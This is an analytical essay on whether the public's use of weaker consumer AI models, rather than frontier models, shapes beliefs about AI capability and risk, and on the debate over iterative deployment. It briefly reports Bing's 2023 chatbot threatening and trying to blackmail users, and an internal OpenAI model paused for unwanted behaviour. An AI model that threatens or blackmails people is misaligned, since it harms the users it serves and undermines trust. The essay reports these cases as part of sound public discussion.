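# Whether the Wide Release of Weaker AI Models Shapes What the Public Believes About AI Risk

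## What people use, what the laboratories have, and what is in dispute

Most people who knowingly use artificial intelligence (AI) do so through a chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers typed or spoken requests. The chatbot runs on a model, the trained system that produces the answers. A company usually offers several models of different strength under one brand. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A consumer model is the one people get by default in a free or cheap product.

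The models people use are seldom the same as those the laboratories have, and some people think this matters for politics. They argue that a public that knows only consumer models will expect too little of AI and so fear it too little. Others defend iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger models to the public, partly so that society can adjust. They think people learn what is coming through wide release. Both sides make assumptions about who uses which models.

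### Who gets which model

Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, ranks the public by access to AI. Free users are at the bottom, followed by paying users, heavy users of the advanced tools, and people who get early previews. At the top are a small group of insiders who try out abilities that everyone else knows only from reports. ChatGPT illustrates the lower levels well because OpenAI publishes which models each subscription includes. The table follows OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) as of the end of October. Its last column covers Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported their extension to cheaper subscriptions in December.

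| Plan | Monthly price | Model in ordinary chat | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | no |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | no |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | since 2 December 2026 |
| Pro | $100 to $500 | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra as an option | since 29 September 2026 |

More powerful models than these are available only to organisations that the laboratories select. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold one called Fable to the public but as of July limited a more powerful related model, Mythos, to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Axios. OpenAI's Sol line also began as a restricted preview for selected partners. Only a laboratory's own staff can run its most advanced models, and outsiders know only what the laboratory chooses to publish about them.

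ChatGPT's free plan is much more generous than it was. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reported that, as late as June 2026, free users could send the default model ten messages every five hours before dropping to a weaker one. In August OpenAI removed the limit on text chats and added a "Think" button that gives the model more time on hard questions, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* also lists web search and, within separate limits, file uploads, data analysis and image creation. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* noted that free users also get some access to ChatGPT Work, the part of the product meant for longer tasks.

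How far free users lag behind depends on what one measures. GPT-6 reached paying subscribers' chats on 7 October and began to reach free users a day later, so by version number the delay was one day. But free users got Luna, and Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out that Luna was the smallest model in the previous generation, GPT-5.6. The lag that matters to the dispute is the time it takes a frontier model's capability to appear in the consumer model. Release dates do not show this, so one would have to take something Astra could do in September and measure how long the free default takes to do it too.

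On everyday questions, the difference may be hard to notice. OpenAI tested the free GPT-5.6 Luna and the paid GPT-5.6 Sol on financial, medical and legal prompts that needed factual detail. For every 100 answers with at least one factual error from an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna gave about 38 and Sol about 32. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline would need to ask many questions to tell the two models apart. The frontier models are known for what Axios describes as long coding and research loops with minimal human intervention, which most people never run.

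### How many people are at each level

The most often repeated figures, over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million paying ones, date from February 2026. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and in early December it announced more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that about one weekly user in twelve pays. The newer subscriber total includes business accounts, while February's 50 million did not. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews, puts the number of paying business users in February at over 9 million. With those included in the February total, paid use has grown by closer to 70% rather than doubling.

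Paying does not guarantee a stronger model either, since Go subscribers get the same Luna model in chat as free users. At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected Go to reach 112 million subscribers within the year and Plus to shrink by 80% to about 9 million, The Information reported. December's total of 100 million subscribers suggests that Go fell short of this. If at least half of them are on Go, at most about one weekly user in 24 has a better default model than the free one. About 3% of US households were paying for AI in February, according to bank data cited by Michigan Public, though many more people have a paid version at work. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the broadcaster that subscribers will always be a minority.

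Many people who have access to a better model don't use it. The clearest evidence is about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users had to pick such a model from a menu. After the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, it had risen from 7% to 24%. So on a typical day before the change, 93% of the people paying $20 a month did not use the most capable models in their subscription. A daily share misses people who use reasoning once a week, and the figures are sixteen months old, from well before the Think button. But they are a reason not to assume that people use the models they have access to.

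Personal agents may change this, because an agent that books a trip displays abilities that a chat about the trip does not. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026 and expects most users to stay on its free tier; by October Muse had passed 10 million users, with shopping among the main activities, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Well, that’s true, but’*. That month Meta also unveiled Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called the company's "first frontier model". OpenAI's Dots can browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects.

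It is too early to make much of this, because ten million people is under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly audience and an agent need not run on its maker's best model. Dots started out on GPT-6 Astra, but in November OpenAI began routing some of their tasks to models that need less computing power, as Forlini reported. Turley has said that a really capable assistant might be too expensive to offer free.

All of these figures are about users, but 51% of US adults do not use chatbots, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. Even so, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. Two thirds said they interact with AI at least several times a week. Since fewer than half use chatbots, at least one adult in six must regularly encounter AI in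 some other form, perhaps in a search summary or a customer-service line. About three in ten named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI, and 8% named robots or science fiction.

Exposure means any contact with AI that could change a person's beliefs. It covers two quite different things, using AI first-hand and hearing about it from a newspaper, a colleague, a film or a company's advertising. A person who has never opened ChatGPT can have been hearing about AI for years, including about frontier models.

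### Three links in the argument

The worry about weak public models is really a chain of claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The access link in the argument is the claim that people mostly encounter models weaker than the frontier. This can be checked against usage figures, and for first-hand use it holds up well at the end of 2026. It would weaken if free AI agents running on frontier models became common. It is also weaker for what people hear about, because news coverage tends to focus on the newest and strongest systems.

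The inference link is that people judge the strongest models by the ones they have used. This is a psychological claim, so usage figures cannot settle it. A free user might conclude that AI is a slightly better search engine. Axios reports that basic information search is the most common use of chatbots among Americans, which would encourage that view. But the same user might reason that the company keeps something better for people who pay, or notice how much the free product has improved since last year and expect more improvement. To test the link, a researcher could randomly assign people models of different strength and then ask what they think the best AI in the world can do.

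The consequence link is the claim that beliefs about what AI can do shape beliefs about its risk, which in turn shape what people ask of government. Researchers could test it by changing what people think AI can do and seeing whether their other views change, such as their estimate of the danger or their support for a law. People can fear a machine because it is stupid, and they can want rules for reasons unrelated to how clever it is, such as jobs or the electricity supply. Still, this is perhaps the easiest link to take for granted, because it seems obvious that a more powerful technology is more frightening.

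The case for iterative deployment depends on versions of the same links. People must draw conclusions about AI from the models they use, and their beliefs about its capabilities must affect their beliefs about its risks. Otherwise, release either teaches people nothing or teaches them things that don't prepare them for danger.

### Capability belief, risk belief and concern

Surveys and commentators often conflate three things that can vary independently. Capability belief is what a person thinks AI can do now or will be able to do by some date. Risk belief is how likely and how bad the person thinks harm from AI is. Concern is how worried the person says they are.

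Ruth, an invented school secretary, uses free ChatGPT to word letters to parents. She finds it handy, though it once gave her the wrong date for a public holiday. She is sure that no AI can complete a long programming job without supervision, and she doubts that one will be able to by 2030, so her capability belief is low. But she also thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will cause a disaster with thousands of deaths in the next twenty years, because she expects hospitals and power companies to put shoddy software in charge to save money. Her risk belief is high because of her low opinion of the technology. When a pollster asks how concerned she is about AI, she says "not too concerned", because her mother is ill and that worries her much more.

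Suppose a swindler phones Ruth and imitates her nephew's voice. She tells the next pollster that she is "very concerned", but if asked how likely the disaster is, she would still say one in five. Her concern has risen while her risk belief has stayed the same. Or suppose a friend shows her an agent that finds, books and pays for a week in Portugal without a mistake. Her capability belief rises. Her risk belief might also rise, if she imagines the swindler using something as competent. It might equally fall, if she had feared shoddy software and the agent seemed reliable. Better information about capability would then make her less afraid, which is the opposite of what people who worry about weak public models expect.

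Pollsters who asked Ruth only how concerned she is would miss most of this. Her answer would also be a poor guide to her views on policy, since she may well say she is not too concerned and still favour strict testing of hospital software.

### What people could be wrong about

Calibration here means how closely the public's stated expectations match what is true or turns out to be true. Forecasters use a stricter definition. If a person is well calibrated in their sense, about 70% of the events that person gives a 70% chance will happen.

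Claims about capability can be checked fairly well, because anyone with access to a model can test whether it finishes a programming job. Predictions about 2030 can't be judged until then. The main problem is that the phrase "AI can" does not name a model. Ruth may be right about Luna and wrong about Astra, so a survey question that leaves the model open will count her as right or mistaken depending on which model its author had in mind. If the strongest models are inside the laboratories, outside experts also have incomplete information, though they have more than Ruth does.

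Beliefs about risk are harder to check. Some harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, are frequent enough to count, so people's guesses about them can be compared with a roughly correct answer. A catastrophe has no such record. Suppose Ruth gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe within twenty years, her brother gives 1%, and none occurs. He gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and she gave it 0.80. Twenty years without a catastrophe are therefore very weak evidence for his estimate over hers, favouring it by a factor of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24.

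Researchers often judge the public's beliefs against expert opinion. This is reasonable where experts have a track record, but they have almost none on catastrophic risk from AI, so a gap between the public and the experts doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. It is easier to show that someone's belief about risk depends on a plainly false belief about capability, as it would if Ruth's brother gave his 1% only because he thinks no AI can write a working program. There is no correct level of concern. At most, concern can be out of proportion to what the same person believes about the risk, and even then Ruth, who has her mother to look after, could fairly object.

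## The arguments for and against teaching the public through release

OpenAI tried an early form of iterative deployment in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company, its former staff and its critics still disagree about what to learn from it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 in February 2019 as a model that could write coherently for a page or more. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages. The February model had 124 million parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Models with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November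 (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

OpenAI wanted the nine months mainly to study the risks of each step, but Solaiman and colleagues also hoped the delay had helped ordinary people get used to trusting what they read slightly less. A participant in a later forum debate suspected that OpenAI had come up with public awareness as a reason for its releases only afterward. The 2019 report partly answers that suspicion because it lists public adaptation as an aim, though this meant adapting to fake text, not to rapid progress in AI.

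The public may not have learned much. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists testimony to Congress about machine-written text and a website where anyone could try the newly released models. People who only followed the news heard about a large model that OpenAI considered risky and let only a few news outlets and research partners try. OpenAI's November summary of its findings included nothing on whether people had become warier.

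One result from the release of GPT-2 bears on whether a weaker model prepares people for a stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found text from models of different sizes. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Anyone who had read the 774-million-parameter model's output therefore had a good idea of how convincing a model twice its size would be. But this was an easy case, because the step was small and anyone who reads the news can judge whether a story sounds plausible. Few people could judge a proof or a large program that way.

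Academics who study language processing reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

Six years later, OpenAI distanced itself from the decision in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers can practise for the jump only by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning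 from the current one.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, rejected this account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that none of the caution depended on expecting a jump. In his view, OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned each time, which was consistent with its present philosophy. He worried more about the burden of proof he saw in the new account. If people remember past caution as alarmism, a company will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back.

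The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, since the reasons they give are fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI did hope in November 2019 that its "test case" would be useful to developers of more powerful models, so rehearsal was part of the purpose. But OpenAI could rehearse for stronger models without expecting a sudden jump. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since moved partly towards Brundage's view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment.

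### The case for release

OpenAI set out its general argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT appeared. It has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will make the world change much faster, and people cope better with a gradual change than with a sudden one.
2. Planning everything in advance is very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
3. People, policymakers and institutions come to understand AI when they have time to experience its benefits and downsides personally.
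4. Mistakes cost less while the systems are weak.

OpenAI concluded that developers should release successively more powerful systems, so that society can work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". This argument assumes that people learn where the technology is going from their personal experience with it, which is the inference link described in the opening section. OpenAI offered no evidence for this assumption, and a person can use a product every day and still learn little about how the technology will develop.

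In 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced that the models inside the laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. She argued that this gives people an intuitive sense of the capabilities and risks and lets them prepare for advanced AI. If the gap is that small, free users see nearly what the laboratories have, which makes the premise more plausible. But the remark also gave at least one publication a reason to expect less of advanced AI. The Decoder, which traced it to an interview with *Fortune*, took it as a sign that no major leap in performance was imminent.

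Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024, has argued that using AI should teach people more than reading about it. His new company, SSI, planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. But in November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He said future AI is so unlike anything people know that they can't imagine it from a description, much as a young person can't imagine being old and frail. He called watching an AI do something "incomparable" to reading an essay about it. He predicted that as AI becomes more visibly powerful, governments and the public will want to do something about it.

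This is a good argument for showing people powerful AI, but a weaker one for showing them the models on free plans. Sutskever himself thinks that AI does not yet feel powerful, even to the people who build it, because it makes mistakes. A model that makes more mistakes than the frontier model would feel even less powerful to its users.

Companies also have other motives for releasing weaker models. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, proposing a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers. Altman wanted to release it soon, before a competitor did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email is about a different product from ChatGPT, and a release with a commercial motive can also educate people. Still, a company that chooses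 releases to keep rivals out has no particular reason to choose the ones that would teach the public most.

A more serious difficulty is that some models may be too dangerous to release widely, as OpenAI acknowledges. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. In 2025 it raised the possibility of limiting models to trusted users, or of releasing only tools that an AI had developed. Altman can imagine periods in which the company trades some of its users' freedom for more resilience against new risks. These restrictions may be sensible, but the public would then have to learn about the most dangerous models some way other than by using them.

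### Is the public still close behind?

Murati's claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The public could not use the model, even by paying. OpenAI had let some of its staff use it, paused access because of unwanted behaviour, and then restored limited access inside the company.

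Two months is a short time, and the post does not show how long the public would wait for a comparable model. The difference in ability matters more. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, so ordinary users might have had a use for it, unlike a specialised mathematical tool. A free user asking for homework help in July 2026 would not have guessed that the model existed. Other restricted releases that year suggest a similar gap in ability.

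The gap between the best public models and the ones people actually talk to can be even larger. Willison (2026) observed in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked how recent its knowledge was, it gave a date two years in the past. He thought the weaker model would surprise people, because they would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest. A user who makes that natural assumption could misjudge what the best models can do.

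Murati's premise is therefore no longer true in general. It is closer to true for everyday questions, where OpenAI's figures on factual errors suggest that the free and paid models of 2026 performed similarly. But people mostly don't need to prepare for AI that is slightly better at everyday questions.

OpenAI's July post also stretches the meaning of iterative deployment. The company credits the practice with helping it find and fix the model's problems, although only its own staff had used the model. Iterative deployment has always been meant both to teach the developer how a system fails and to give society experience with it. Use by staff does only the first. The public learned about this model from what OpenAI wrote rather than from using it.

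### What people may learn from a weak model

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, made the best-known recent statement of the opposite worry. In April 2026 he posted on X that the gap in how people understood AI was growing. He said one group had tried free ChatGPT the year before and let the experience shape their views "a little too much". They laughed at its mistakes and shared videos of the voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The other group paid for the newest models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* lists the models he meant, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, used within tools that let them write and run code.

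Karpathy argues in his post that many people underestimate AI because they judge it by free and outdated models, which do not reflect what the newest ones can do. He also thought that the professional users took the capabilities, their rate of improvement and the consequences for computer security much more seriously. That is a version of the consequence link, from beliefs about capability to beliefs about risk.

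His evidence came from his own social media feed. People who joke about AI online aren't a representative sample of free users, and people who pay $200 a month for a coding tool probably thought well of AI before they subscribed. The post makes it plausible that people draw this mistaken inference, but it can't show how common the mistake is.

Karpathy also argues that even people who pay for the best model may not notice the progress, because much of it is in technical work. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the result, for instance by running a program's tests. It is much harder to check automatically whether a letter is well written. Companies also earn more from business customers who want software, so they put more effort into coding.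 If OpenAI gave Ruth its strongest model tomorrow, her letters to parents might get a little better, but she could still doubt that any AI can finish a long programming job.

A related worry is that harmless systems make people complacent. If the first widely used systems do little visible harm, people will conclude that AI in general is harmless, and support for precautions will come too late for later, more dangerous systems. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, applies this worry to OpenAI's reading of its own history. He argues that AI is improving exponentially, so anyone who responds only to the effects already visible will respond too late. He thinks the GPT-2 episode illustrates the danger if people remember only that OpenAI looked silly.

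This argument has some merit, because a precaution against a one-in-ten chance of harm will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, even if taking it was right every time. OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that it wasn't sure its decision was right and called it an experiment. We can learn little about whether the decision was reasonable from the fact that nothing terrible followed.

Defenders of release can reply that use also exposes people to the downsides, which is why OpenAI mentions them. An early test of this reply was not encouraging. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that threatened some of its users. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander recalled that it had tried to blackmail people and that everyone laughed it off because it had harmed nobody. He was giving his impression of the public reaction,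 not citing a survey. But the episode shows that low stakes, which limit the harm from a mistake, can also make the mistake a poor warning.

A second reply is that false alarms also breed complacency. If companies describe each new model as dangerous and people then find that it seems harmless, they may stop listening. The academics who thought GPT-2 was a publicity stunt had more or less stopped listening after a single announcement.

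### Small steps and slow steps

Alexander's main objection to OpenAI's 2023 argument was that it did not support what OpenAI was doing. A company that wanted society to adjust would release one model, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not work in secret for years and then release everything at once.

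His objection distinguishes two meanings of "gradual", small steps and long pauses between them. If AI improves by 12 units over three years, 12 releases give the public one unit every three months, while three releases give it four units once a year. More releases make each step smaller but leave less time to get used to it, and people have to absorb four units a year either way. Only slower development allows both small steps and long pauses. Twelve one-unit steps, with a year to adjust to each, would take 12 years.

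A company also can't fully control the size of the steps. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always manage this, since some systems might differ significantly from anything deployed before.

Alexander considered several reasons why OpenAI might still want to hurry. Careful developers need a lead over careless ones so that they can slow down later, when safety research can study more dangerous systems. Rapid research now also uses up the easy improvements, after which progress depends on expensive computers that nobody can build quickly or in secret. In both cases, OpenAI would give up time now to gain some later. Alexander was sceptical. OpenAI's rivals had produced comparable models within months, so he saw no lead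 that would let it slow down later.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put rough numbers on this kind of trade in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was considering research on agents built from language models, which was then getting little investment. He guessed that if such research speeds up AI progress by a day now, about half a day comes back later because the easy improvements are gone. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the half day returned would cancel the day lost. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the returned time from 0 to 0.9 days, which would make the net effect anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He thought it was unclear whether the effect was positive or negative, so someone who argues that fast releases give society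 more time needs a better estimate than his.

Another proposal is to keep the pace of development the same but make fewer, larger releases. In the forum debate mentioned above, one participant suggested that OpenAI should have held back the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and released it in 2023 alongside the stronger GPT-4. He thought this would have delayed competitors by a few months without making the public any less alert. Another participant objected that it was ChatGPT that had alerted the public, so delaying it would have delayed their reaction too. The first participant replied that the greater shock of going straight to GPT-4 would have made up for the delay, though he admitted he wasn't sure.

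The other participant pointed out that GPT-4 would still have had tight usage limits, so most people would have formed their views on GPT-3.5 anyway. This argument seems better to me, because a jump in the frontier model's abilities can startle only the people who use that model or hear about it. To startle everyone else, a company has to make the jump in its free product.

### Waiting for an alarm

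Alexander's third possible reason for haste was that a stronger AI will at some point do something really frightening, perhaps kill a few people with a drone. Everyone would then agree that AI is dangerous, and governments could act together. It would be better for this to happen five years before truly dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not count on such a moment. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even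 as the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and so saw only people who looked calm.

Yudkowsky pointed out that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would serve as such an alarm for AI, because people can always argue about what a sign means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude either that AI was advancing or that chess was easier than they had thought.

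Yudkowsky also explained why people close to the technology are often wrong about it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. According to Yudkowsky, experts who thought AGI was far off often cited their daily work with AI systems, which showed them how stupid those systems still were. If contact with flawed systems can mislead researchers, it could easily mislead someone who uses one to write letters.

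Yudkowsky was writing for researchers who wanted to put off safety work, and he did not discuss products for the public. A defender of release could still borrow his account of alarms, because wide release has created a kind of common knowledge. Ruth knows that her colleagues use ChatGPT, and they know that she does. But the school office's common knowledge is that AI is handy for letters, and that gives nobody social permission to treat AI as an emergency.

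His argument therefore counts against relying on any one release or accident to change everyone's mind at once. It doesn't show that release is useless, because people can change their minds gradually, and a law can pass without everyone agreeing that AI is dangerous.

### Telling people about stronger models

Christiano's post mainly argued for another way of informing people: researchers should publish what existing models can and can't do, including the tests they use and their results for particular systems. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that, without a serious incident, evidence about dangerous capabilities is likely to be a main driver of policy. He thought this information mattered most to people outside the field, because those who work with the models already have a good sense of what they can do.

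An obvious drawback is that information about AI capabilities can also attract investment and speed up AI development. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing it were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He acknowledged that his post did not make a complete or convincing argument. At least one critic in the comments rejected his claim that better agents would be good for safety but still thought sharing the information was good overall.

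Under the proposal, a company can publish what a model did without letting anyone use it, so the public can still learn about models that are too dangerous to release. This also helps with Karpathy's point about technical work, since Ruth will never ask an AI to restructure a large program but can read that one did it in an hour.

Sutskever, by contrast, thinks that descriptions don't get through to people. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that the excitement over OpenClaw, an AI agent, may have been so great because it was the first time many non-technical people had experienced the newest models at work. That supports Sutskever's view, but it is one person's guess about one product. It would take experiments to find out whether telling people works as well as showing them.

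### Four alternatives to present practice

Arguments about release often compare the present arrangement with only one alternative, usually whichever makes it look best or worst. At least four alternatives are worth distinguishing.

| Policy | What the public can use | How the public learns about the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| No release until AI is very advanced | Nothing new for years | News, leaks and company statements |
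| Equal access to the strongest models | The frontier model | First-hand, if people try hard tasks |
| Fewer, larger releases | A model that stays the same for long periods | Occasional large jumps, with news in between |
| The same releases, with public reports on stronger models | A weaker model | Published tests and demonstrations |

OpenAI's argument is strongest against a policy of no release. A public that had never used a chatbot could judge AI only from essays, and a company that kept everything secret would meet all its surprises at once. Sutskever saw one real advantage in releasing nothing, that a company without products can stay out of the commercial "rat race", but he expected even SSI to end up releasing its system gradually. Few critics of present practice want secrecy followed by a sudden release. Alexander thought many plans were better than either that or going at full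 speed. Showing that no release would be worse does little to defend the present arrangement against the other three policies.

Equal access would address the part of Karpathy's complaint that concerns free and outdated models, but it would do much less about people who never try a hard task. Before GPT-5, most paying subscribers did not use the reasoning models available to them on a given day, so access alone may not change what people see. The risk of misuse is also greatest with equal access, because everyone, including criminals, would get the strongest models. Access could never be fully equal, because a company has to test a model internally before anyone else gets it.

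There is still a case for wider access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that developers who choose who gets early access invite charges of favouritism and of manipulating how the public sees their product. Sometimes access widens without the developer's consent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and how somebody leaked the model itself twelve days later.

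Fewer and larger releases might make people notice progress, as argued on the forum, but they would worsen the weak-model problem between releases. If the frontier advances steadily and each release gives the public the newest model, the model people use is on average six weeks old with releases every three months and six months old with one release a year. Large jumps also weaken OpenAI's premise that mistakes do little harm, because each new model is further from anything people have experience with. The case for this policy assumes that surprise teaches people more than familiarity does, and neither side of the forum debate had evidence on that.

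Public reports don't change the releases, so people still learn whatever they would from using the models. The main objection is that the reports may help competitors. A participant in another forum discussion worried that detailed disclosures would point rivals towards the right research and help them raise money. That objection applies less to reports on what a model can do than to reports on how the developer built it.

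Reports also inform the public only if people believe them. In February 2019 OpenAI did more or less what this policy proposes. It released a small model and described a stronger one, with samples of its writing, but many experts suspected a publicity stunt. Outside testing would help if the testers don't depend on the company's goodwill. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a board could oversee access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

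Slower development is a separate choice that could go with any of these policies. Alexander's objection is an argument for slowing down, and no arrangement of free plans, previews and reports would answer it. Karpathy's complaint is about what people see of existing AI, which a company could address without slowing down.

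## What a user can infer from a weaker model

Karpathy complained that people who judge AI by free and outdated models underestimate it. How much they underestimate it depends on how far the free model lags and how fast AI is improving. Two simple mathematical models, one of capability and one of risk, illustrate what a careful person could conclude from using a weak AI. Both use simplified numbers and do not describe how people actually think.

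### How far ahead the frontier is

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a nonprofit that tests AI, rates each model by the length of the tasks it can finish. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the AI usually works several times faster than the expert.

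Suppose the frontier model's time horizon doubles every *d* months, and the consumer model can do what the frontier model could do *L* months ago. The frontier model's horizon has doubled *L/d* times since then, so it is now 2^(*L/d*) times as long as the consumer model's. With a lag of 12 months and a doubling time of 4 months, the factor is 2³, or 8. If Ruth's free chatbot has even odds of finishing a one-hour task, the best model has even odds of finishing an eight-hour task.

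The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table gives the frontier's lead at each rate.

| Lag | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
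| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 13 times | 48 times | about 300 times |

At the most recent rate, a one-year lag means a factor of 17 rather than 8. A user who knows the lag is a year but assumes the 2019 rate will get 3.6, which is too low by a factor of almost five. With a three-month lag the same mistake hardly matters, but with a two-year lag the estimate is too low by a factor of about 23, because doubling the lag squares the error. This is a good reason to keep free models close to the frontier, since people then don't need to know the growth rate.

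The lag also includes the time since a person last tried the product. The free users Karpathy described had formed their views the year before. If their model was already a year behind the frontier, their picture of AI was two years old. With a four-month doubling time, the frontier time horizon would have grown by a factor of 64 over those two years. METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Anyone who gave up on AI after trying the first would underestimate the second's horizon by a factor of about 90.

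A regular user could in principle work out the growth rate on their own. If capability grows by a constant factor each year and the free model is a year behind the frontier, the frontier is ahead of today's free model by the same factor that today's free model is ahead of last year's. Someone who has watched the free model go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in a year should put the frontier at 64 hours. People who think of growth as a fixed amount per year are likely to add another seven hours and wrongly estimate 15. Psychologists have run experiments on such estimates. The method also requires giving the model hard tasks in both years. Ruth's letters were easy for both versions, so she has seen almost no growth.

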